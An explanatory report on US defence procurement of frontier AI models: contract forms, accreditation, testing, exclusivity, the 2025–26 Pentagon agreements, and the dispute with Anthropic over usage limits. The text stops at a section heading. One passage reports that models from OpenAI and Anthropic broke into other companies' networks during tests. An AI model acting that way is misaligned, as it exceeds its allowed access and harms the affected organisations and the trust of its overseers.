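# Defence procurement of frontier AI: exclusive contracts, decision speed and the risk of an arms race

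## How defence ministries buy AI models, and what exclusivity means

Defence ministries buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, for use in intelligence, planning and targeting. A handful of private companies develop these models, mainly for civilian customers. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon; the Trump administration calls it the Department of War) has signed agreements with several of the developers since 2025. Each ministry has its own contract forms and security grades, but all of them must sign a contract, clear the model for sensitive data, connect it, test it and keep it up to date. The American rules are public in enough detail to follow a purchase through all of these steps.

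### One purchase, from need to use

Suppose the intelligence staff of an American army headquarters receives several thousand reports a day, many of them classified Secret. The staff wants a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, to summarise the reports and answer questions about them.

Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes several ways a contracting officer can buy such a model. The most common is to buy it as ordinary commercial software. The government then starts from the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy (the supplier's rules on what its model may be used for), and has to bargain, and often pay, for anything wider. An agency that gets AI as an added feature of office software has less room to negotiate, because changing the AI terms means reopening the whole licence. A fully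 negotiated contract gives the officer the most freedom within ordinary procurement rules to write terms on data and use, but it is slow, so agencies in a hurry tend to avoid it.

The Pentagon also uses other transaction agreements, a US contract form for prototypes that is exempt from most ordinary federal procurement rules. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives their history. Congress first allowed them in 1989, for research at a single Pentagon agency, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch, which attracts companies that would otherwise avoid government work. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the defence secretary made them the default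 for programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway.

A finished commercial model hardly looks like a prototype, but in law it can be part of one. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, as amended to December 2024, includes a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies". The officer must also meet one of four conditions:

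- a nontraditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project;
- all the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

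The "nontraditional" contractor category is broad enough to include Microsoft, which GAO lists with $1.7 billion in obligations over four years. A senior official must approve in writing the agreement for any prototype expected to cost more than $100 million. Above $500 million, the Pentagon must also give the congressional defence committees 30 days' notice.

If the Pentagon chose a prototype's supplier competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award that supplier the production contract without a new competition. The winner of a small pilot can therefore end up with a much larger contract. GAO found that the Pentagon does not systematically track the standard production contracts that follow from prototypes, so it is unclear how often this happens.

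Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to the government's actions must usually keep working and claim money afterwards. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the statute behind that procedure does not cover other transaction agreements. The parties to those agreements have only the remedies and termination rights they wrote into them.

Even after a contract is signed, the headquarters staff needs security accreditation before the model can go on its network. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the rules. Its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sorts data into four impact levels. Level 2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, Level 5 covers unclassified information that needs further protection, and Level 6 covers classified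 information up to Secret. Other rules apply to anything above Secret.

Approval comes in two stages. The Pentagon first grants a provisional authorization, for a stated impact level, to the cloud service on which the model runs. The manager of each system must then obtain an authority to operate from an official who accepts the remaining risk. From Level 4 upwards, only US citizens, nationals or residents with equivalent legal status may administer the system, and the data must stay where the United States has jurisdiction. Level 6 also requires that the cloud be the Pentagon's own or the federal government's, and that it stand alone or connect to Secret networks. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps a separate Secret Region for this level.

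So the headquarters cannot use the version of a model that the public reaches over the internet. The supplier, or a partner, has to install a copy in one of the closed clouds and get it approved there. A supplier that has already done this has a head start over its competitors, whatever the terms of its contract.

The model then needs the reports themselves, which it gets through a platform, the software that connects models to military data and users. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes one such platform as a central point of access to the military's many data sources, with a set of AI tools for working on them. Often a company other than the developer sells the platform, so the model reaches the staff through two contracts, one between the ministry and the platform company and one between the platform company and the developer. Tillipman warns that the terms a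 developer negotiated directly with the government may then not determine how soldiers use its model.

Before relying on the summaries, the headquarters should want test and evaluation, which means checking before and during use that a system works, is secure and fails in tolerable ways. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) describes a demanding version for AI. Testers withhold a set of test data from the developer, including conditions absent from the training data. They try to deceive the model and corrupt its data. They also test the people who work with it, to see whether they notice and react when the system behaves unexpectedly. Testers need the training data, the model's design and its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to do this.

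The manual does not apply to the headquarters' purchase because it excludes generative AI, the class of models that produce text, images or code, until test procedures for it mature. A buyer of a language model can borrow the manual's methods but gets no binding procedure from it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Pentagon also lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. Answering any question an analyst may type is one such use.

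Even a headquarters that wants to test thoroughly faces practical obstacles. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials across the federal government said they had difficulty getting technical experts to evaluate suppliers' proposals. GAO also found that the Pentagon and three other agencies did not systematically collect lessons from earlier AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked. Toh and Ayoub doubt whether the Pentagon can always see the data it would need to check a proprietary system. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a model may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. For example, a model can do well on a standard summarising test but leave out information that a commander needs.

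Contractual and technical limits can both restrict how staff use a model day to day. The contract may apply the supplier's usage policy or replace it with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use the model for any legal purpose regardless of that policy. The technical limits are the refusals the supplier trained into the model and any filters it runs alongside. Tillipman argues that enforcement depends in practice on these technical limits. A supplier that runs the model itself can block a use as it happens, but one that has handed over a copy for a closed network may have little beyond the contract and the trained refusals.

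Some months later the supplier releases a better model, and much of the work starts again. The time between a model's release and its routine use by a military is the fielding time. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every four months and a military needs twelve months to accredit and test each one. If the military can process every release in parallel, its staff always works with a model that is at least twelve months old and three releases behind. If it can process only one at a time, each model is twelve months old when it enters use and twenty-four months old when it is replaced.

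DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon's office for operational testing, expects the side that can improve its software most rapidly and reliably to have the advantage in future conflicts. Speed and reliability are in tension, because shorter tests get software to users sooner but leave more faults for them to discover. The Pentagon's manual, for the kinds of AI it covers, calls for testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue after fielding, and for a way to return to an earlier version.

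### How a model differs from an aircraft

A ministry that orders a combat aircraft usually writes the requirement, pays for much of the development and uses the aircraft for decades. In its 2026 review of 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, GAO still found "slow, linear development approaches". The slow pace at least gives testers a fixed product to examine.

A defence ministry buys a frontier model after it has been developed, and is one customer among many. According to GAO, industry leads the development of AI and has reportedly invested over $250 billion in it. A military order of a few hundred million dollars is small by comparison, so a ministry that threatens to switch suppliers has less leverage than it would over a company that depends on defence contracts. The supplier also sets the timetable. It replaces its models every few months because its civilian competitors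 do, and may stop supporting a version that a military has only just finished testing.

A model's decision rules emerge from patterns in its training data; engineers do not write them line by line, as they would for a flight computer. A buyer who dislikes a refusal therefore cannot remove it by deleting a line of code, and a new version may behave differently in ways that nobody intended.

Contractors routinely limit what the government may do with their products, as Washington Technology notes, and anyone who buys a commercial product on commercial terms should expect such limits. The means of enforcing them on AI models are newer. An aircraft maker in dispute with an air force can withhold spare parts, but the aircraft itself will not normally block a particular mission. An AI developer can train its model to refuse particular requests.

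The last difference, which bears directly on exclusivity, is that AI models can be copied. Only one country can hold a given aircraft at a time, but a developer can serve the same model to thousands of customers at once, at little extra cost per copy. One state's purchase therefore does not reduce the supply available to its rivals. Only a promise, a law or a decision by the developer can keep a model from other buyers.

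### Four meanings of "exclusive"

People use "exclusive" for at least four arrangements, which give power to different parties. This section uses a fictional developer, Northlight, as the supplier in each.

Under exclusive supply, a supplier sells a model or version to one state or group of states and withholds it from others. For example, Northlight sells its newest model to one government and agrees not to sell it to any other. That government gains power over its rivals, but only until they get an equally good model from another developer or an equally good open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and modify it. Northlight will want payment for the customers it gives up.

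Sole reliance, by contrast, is a buyer's dependence on one supplier for a function, whether or not a contract requires it. It gives the supplier power over the buyer. If Northlight is the only developer approved for the Secret network, and every headquarters builds its routines around Northlight's model, Northlight can raise its price, insist on its usage policy or threaten to leave. Rival states can still buy the same model. Sole reliance can arise without anyone planning it, through slow accreditation or a production award made without competition. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that federal guidance of April 2025 tells agencies to include contract terms that guard against such lock-in.

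A government can also exclude a supplier by order, as when the defence minister bars Northlight from military contracts and its competitors divide up the work. This gives the government power over Northlight and over every other developer that might hold out for its own terms, since they can see what happened to Northlight. In the United States, the government can do this through a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems or contracts. Tillipman identifies two statutes that provide for it, one in the part of federal law on the armed forces and one in the part on public contracts. Officials have more commonly associated the designation with threats from foreign adversaries, according to Washington Technology.

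In a restricted release, a developer gives a model, or its full capabilities, only to selected users. Northlight judges its new model too dangerous for general sale and offers it to twelve organisations it has chosen. This gives Northlight power over everyone who wants the model, including ministries, and gives the twelve organisations an advantage over those left out.

These arrangements can overlap, and one can turn into another. If Northlight released a model to only one ministry, outsiders could not tell this from exclusive supply, but the ministry's advantage would last only until Northlight released the model to someone else. A government that has two accredited suppliers and bars one of them then depends entirely on the other.

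### Decision speed, arms races and the security dilemma

Ministries often justify these purchases by pointing to speed and to what a rival is doing. Three terms from military and political studies recur in this argument.

Decision speed is how quickly a headquarters acts on information after receiving it. The advantage goes to the faster side, so a headquarters that cuts its time from six hours to two is still slower than an opponent that needs one hour.

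In an arms race, rival states each build up military capability in response to the other. Two states that buy similar equipment for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race, and it is disputed whether the rivalry over AI counts as one.

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive preparations make another state feel less safe, so it prepares in turn. Both can end up better armed but no safer, even if neither wanted a conflict.

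Seven recent cases from the United States, China and Europe bear on three questions. Does an exclusive contract give a state a lasting advantage over its rivals, given how easily developers copy and replace models? How much are faster decisions worth to a military, in money and in results? Does rivalry between states lead them to use models before anyone has tested them properly?

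## The Pentagon's agreements with several AI companies, 2025 to 2026

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with four American developers of frontier models: Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025), which is the most the Pentagon may spend under it. Actual spending can stay far below the ceiling. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed, about $2 million on OpenAI's contract, 1 per cent of the ceiling.

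The Pentagon signed with four competitors at once, and no publicly known term requires any of them to withhold its models from other states. The agreements are therefore poor evidence about exclusive contracts, under which a company supplies only one state. They are better evidence about reliance on a single company, since a ministry signs with several partly to avoid that.

### What the Pentagon bought in July 2025

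The contracts stayed secret for more than a year, until The Intercept, an American news site, obtained over 400 pages of contract documents and amendments through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements to build prototypes of AI tools for all of the armed forces. The prototypes are to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Their intended uses include logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting". Such a broad purpose suits a prototype, because neither side can know in advance which uses will work, but it also gives a supplier little ground to object to any particular use.

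Besides the supply of software, all four agreements cover "information sharing", under which the company and the Pentagon exchange data. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models and to hold "threat ideation exercises". The reasons given in the contracts are that developers know what is coming next and that the Pentagon wants to avoid "strategic surprise". Early knowledge of a new model could also help the Pentagon field it sooner, because it could plan accreditation and tests before the release.

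Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the forecasts because she sees a conflict of interest in asking companies to report the risks of their own products. She wants independent assessment instead. She also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. A developer knows its unreleased model better than anyone outside the company does, which is a good reason to ask it for a forecast. But the Pentagon still needs technical experts to check the forecast, and officials told GAO that these experts are hard to get. DefenseScoop, a trade news site, asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, and did not get a full answer.

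The suppliers' engineers also take part in the work. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher whom Biddle interviewed, describes them as working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her description is harsher than the contracts' own language, but Biddle also concludes from the papers that the Pentagon expects the companies to influence how the military uses their models. This arrangement can make the military reliant on a single supplier even if no clause requires it, because engineers who have fitted a model to a headquarters' data and routines know things that a competitor's engineers would have to learn from scratch.

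By March 2026, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under the pilot programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence data. It was not yet using models from Google, OpenAI or xAI on classified systems.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon wanted OpenAI's models to refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, includes a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with that number.

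OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. Even on this account, the Pentagon had asked for the phrase. But The Intercept had requested only executed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the journalists to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon representative later said that the phrase appears in no active contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. Both parties to the contract now give the same account, but OpenAI has not published the full text that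 would confirm it.

The request has an ordinary military reason. OpenAI's public chatbot refuses to help plan an attack or choose targets for a strike. An intelligence officer who wants a summary of reports on bombings could run into refusals that are meant to stop a would-be bomber and serve no purpose in that setting. Khlaaf, however, thinks "minimal refusal rates" probably means a model with few or no safeguards. A developer could in principle train a model to discuss explosives with analysts and still refuse to pick a target, but the phrase does not distinguish between those two requests. The wording matters more if Tillipman is right that a supplier's restrictions depend in practice on technical limits, because a model that hardly ever refuses would leave the supplier to rely on its filters and its contract.

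The Pentagon heavily redacted many of the papers, including the page with this clause. OpenAI's later agreement extends its services to classified networks and still refers to models for "mission" use. Redactions cover significant parts of that agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how those models differ from the commercial ones. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' papers on classified networks.

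### Eight companies on classified networks

Anthropic had the only frontier model on classified networks until it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on the model's use. The Pentagon reached agreements for classified work with xAI and OpenAI in February and with Google in April. On 1 May it announced a longer list of companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the morning press release named seven and that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later.

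The eight companies supply different things:

- OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, develop proprietary models.
- Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, represent what TechSpot calls a push toward open-source models. Nvidia's contribution is its Nemotron models.
- Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle sell the cloud computing on which models run. Oracle (2026) announced its own part as an agreement for classified cloud networks.

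The eight suppliers therefore do not give the Pentagon eight interchangeable frontier models. Reflection, one of the eight, had not released any model to the public by July 2026, when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary asking, among other things, why the Pentagon had chosen the company.

The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers networks at Impact Level 6, for data up to Secret, and at Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. It uses the word "agreements" for all eight companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that a Pentagon official told newspapers that some of the companies had active contracts and the others had made agreements, with formal contracts to follow. The official did not name the companies in either group.

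OpenAI said that the announcement referred to the agreement it had made earlier in the year, and xAI and Google had also reached deals before May. ThePrint lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Reflection and Amazon as companies with new agreements, and Oracle then joined them. It is reasonable to guess from these dates that the earlier deals were closer to a contract, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this.

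The Pentagon did not disclose how much it would pay, if anything, or when the models would be available. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI had been approved for the classified networks, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* found it unclear whether all eight had full authorisation or some were still in the process of getting it. The press release fits DefenseScoop's account better, since it says only that the companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products.

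Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained the longer list by saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and said he had sought several kinds of supplier. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, called the step overdue. In her view, users who can put the same question to several models learn sooner that the models differ in accuracy and speed, which helps guard against trusting any machine too readily.

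Warren (2026) suspects another motive, that the Pentagon is using the other suppliers as leverage against Anthropic. She cites press reports that officials hoped the new deals would push the company to drop its reservations about "any lawful use". The two explanations are compatible, because a buyer with seven other suppliers is safer if one leaves and also has more bargaining power over the one that holds out. Warren requested the full text of all eight agreements and an answer on whether their terms were identical, both by 20 July. According to her letter, the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow lawful operational use.

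### Terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons

That phrase follows the "any lawful use" requirement in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Only three of the companies' agreements have had further terms made public, and only in part. OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's contract is classified, but Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* relay some of its wording, as reported by The Information, a technology news site. The only public account of Nvidia's terms comes from one unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times.

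| | OpenAI | Google | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Lawful operational use |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data | Model "should not be used for" mass surveillance; an exception for human oversight may apply | Use must be consistent with civil liberties and constitutional rights |
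| Autonomous weapons | Model will not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | Model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control | No specific term reported |
| Control of safeguards | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Users can modify the models |

Critics say that terms like these only restate existing law, so the military gives up nothing by accepting them. Some critics relied only on how the negotiations went. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *All Lawful Use* reports that because the defence secretary had refused Anthropic's conditions, observers suspected that OpenAI had accepted weaker ones. The contract language is better evidence than the sequence of negotiations, and it supports the critics more on weapons than on surveillance.

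OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren points out. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon judges what is appropriate. If it decided that a weapon could properly fire without a person's approval, the clause would not bar OpenAI's model from directing it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) likewise observes that the public commitment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stays close to existing policy and stops short of Anthropic's condition.

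OpenAI has two main replies. The first is that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, so a later change would not widen what the Pentagon may do with its models. If so, the contract does more than restate the law, because it preserves the present rules for this supplier. The published extracts only partly support the claim. They give the date of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and policy in general, with no date, though the unpublished parts of the contract may supply one.

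The second reply rests on technical control. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters on them and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. This is a real restriction that the law does not impose, but Bloomberg Government notes that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision systems too, although operators can cut them off more easily. OpenAI's models are also part of a Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms, in which they translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions for the drones but do not independently direct a weapon. OpenAI considers that work consistent with its usage policy.

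OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days. The extracts of 28 February barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with a list of existing laws and orders. After widespread criticism of the vague wording, described in The Intercept (2026), OpenAI announced additional language on 2 March that rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially purchased personal data. Warren says that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, and she counts this among the dangers of an "all lawful use" standard. If such purchases are lawful, the new language forbids something the law permits, and the critics' claim does not hold for it.

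The new language still covers only intentional surveillance. It leaves open whether analysts may use the model on data that were collected for another purpose but contain information about Americans. Warren asked the Pentagon whether the eight agreements allow such incidental surveillance.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services. Poulson found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract at the time to train staff of US Cyber Command on its platform. Paul Nakasone, now a member of OpenAI's board, used to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA. The contract does not contradict the announcement, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, but a reader of the announcement could easily have assumed that OpenAI had weaker ties to the intelligence agencies than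 it did.

Google's reported terms are weaker. They list what the model "should not be used for", but give Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The exception for "appropriate human oversight and control" may apply to mass surveillance as well as weapons, because the sentence names both before stating the condition. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google says it remains committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It considers providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms a responsible way to support national security.

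The Pentagon has a serious argument for refusing to give companies a veto over military decisions. In a democracy, those decisions belong to officials who answer to voters and courts, while a company answers to its owners. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over such decisions, a description Anthropic rejects. The argument is strongest where the law settles what officials may do, and weaker for uses Congress has not yet addressed, because permitting every lawful use leaves the choice there to the Pentagon alone.

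Nvidia's reported terms name only general legal standards, and the supplier of an open model would have few technical means to enforce anything further. However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves safety and security. The Pentagon's test manual for other kinds of AI gives his argument some support, since it says testers need a model's design and trained parameters, which buyers of a closed model may never see.

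### GenAI.mil and the wait for usable models

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for using commercial AI models on unclassified work, including sensitive data up to Impact Level 5. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini came first and that officials promised Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon afterwards. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, but the dispute with Anthropic stopped the plan to add Claude.

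All four companies had held contracts since July 2025. Pentagon staff got the first model on the portal about five months later, and the second and third after more than thirteen months. For over eight months in between, they could choose only Google's models there. On classified networks, Claude had been the only frontier model. Although the Pentagon had four suppliers under contract, for a time it relied on one on the portal and another on classified networks, and no known clause required it to do so.

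The portal spread quickly even without a choice of models. The Pentagon counted over 1.3 million users by 1 May 2026, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports almost 1.7 million on 2 July, about half of the people with access. These figures count everyone who has used the portal, not how often they used it. The Pentagon also reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. If that meant 50 million, users averaged fewer than two prompts a week.

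The numbers also don't establish that the work improved. The press release of 1 May says that staff are cutting many tasks from months to days, but it gives no example or measurement. Warren complains that the Pentagon cited only the amount of use as evidence of success. A count of prompts doesn't help a headquarters find out whether a summary leaves out something important. Kahn suggests that users compare the answers of several models, which became feasible on the portal only at the end of August.

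Even then, the military products lacked some features of the civilian ones. The military version of ChatGPT began with conversations, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon said that further features would follow. It is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. While Gemini was the only model on offer, staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with a model's help. Some of these may need rebuilding before they work with another company's model, so being able to select a different model does not by itself remove the work of switching.

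The delay is a reason to see the May agreements for classified networks as the start of a process. Secret networks require stricter accreditation than the portal does, and the Pentagon has given no dates for them. A second supplier protects the Pentagon against losing the first only once its model is running on the same network and staff have learned to use it.

### The General Services Administration's clause

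Each supplier has so far negotiated its own terms with the Pentagon. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has tried to standardise some terms for language models. It proposed a contract clause in March 2026, proposed a narrower version in June and issued the final one on 28 September, according to The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause applies to new solicitations (government invitations to bid) from 19 October 2026.

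The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data go directly into the model or come out of it. It excludes products in which AI is incidental and most systems that a contractor uses only internally. Suppliers keep ownership of their models but may not use government data to train or improve models for other customers without authorisation. They must generally report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovery. They must also provide for securely deleting the data and for moving them elsewhere, which should make it easier to change suppliers.

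The clause does not automatically apply to most defence purchases, because it belongs to GSA's acquisition rules and the Pentagon buys under separate ones. GSA plans to include it in its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which federal agencies, including military offices, can order. The clause should then apply to military orders placed through the Schedule. It would apply to other transaction agreements only if both sides wrote it in. Its requirements concern data, subcontractors, security reports and system performance, so a military office that ordered a model under the clause would still have to agree terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons with the supplier.

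## Claude as the only frontier model on classified networks

When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over terms of use in February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic had no exclusive contract, but it had gone through the security steps earlier than its competitors, and the Pentagon had come to depend on it.

### How Claude got there first

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the government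 authorised Claude for data at Impact Levels 4 and 5.

A month later, the Pentagon signed its contracts with all four developers. By then, its staff had been using Claude Gov for four months. A competitor that began an equally long vetting on the day of the signing would have finished in January 2027. But in 2026, once the Pentagon had a reason to hurry, it moved much of its classified work to other companies' models within months, so it could probably have had a second model in place before the dispute if it had made this a priority.

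Accounts differ over whether Claude was the only frontier model in the Pentagon's classified work or one of a few. The evidence suggests it was the only one until the break with Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael admitted in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". The other three developers' models were still not on its classified systems in March 2026.

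"Among the few" is accurate for the companies under contract and for the months after the break, when other models came into classified use while Claude was being phased out. Michael did not say when the sole reliance began. He was speaking only of the Pentagon, so an intelligence agency outside it may have used another company's model.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for commercial customers. It allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person's decision.

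In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

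Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully buy the location records of millions of people but lack the staff to read them, whereas a model could read them all without any change in the law. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. The concern about reliability could lapse as models improve, but the one about surveillance would last until Congress changed the law.

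Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. He said the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon did not accept this distinction, because a ban on a category of use also rules out every operation within it.

### From ultimatum to designation

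Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

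Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

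Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received two notices on 4 March, each under a different statute, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told all its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

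### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is about who controls military operations. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote in April that the military needs full access to any model inside its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

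Someone has to interpret even a narrow limit. An officer may think a search of phone records is aimed at a foreign network, while the supplier thinks it includes too many Americans. A missile-defence system may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, and the two sides may disagree over whether that makes it an autonomous weapon. Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the Pentagon took it as a demand for an approval role in the chain of command.

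The Pentagon also worries about unexpected refusals. A buyer cannot tell from the finished model which requests its training will lead it to refuse. If Claude helped run a defensive system and refused a request during an attack, people could die before anyone found a workaround. A commander cannot overrule the model, and approving a replacement takes months.

The government also said that it would not have been enough to stop buying from Anthropic directly. Contractors build Claude into products that they sell to the military, so the military could still receive the model through a subcontract.

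Michael set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, again when it asked for an approval role, and further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he held it against the company that its leadership had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. Unlike the complaints about terms and approval, the complaint about the press does not fit the Pentagon's argument about control, and it caused the government most of its trouble in California.

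### Anthropic's case

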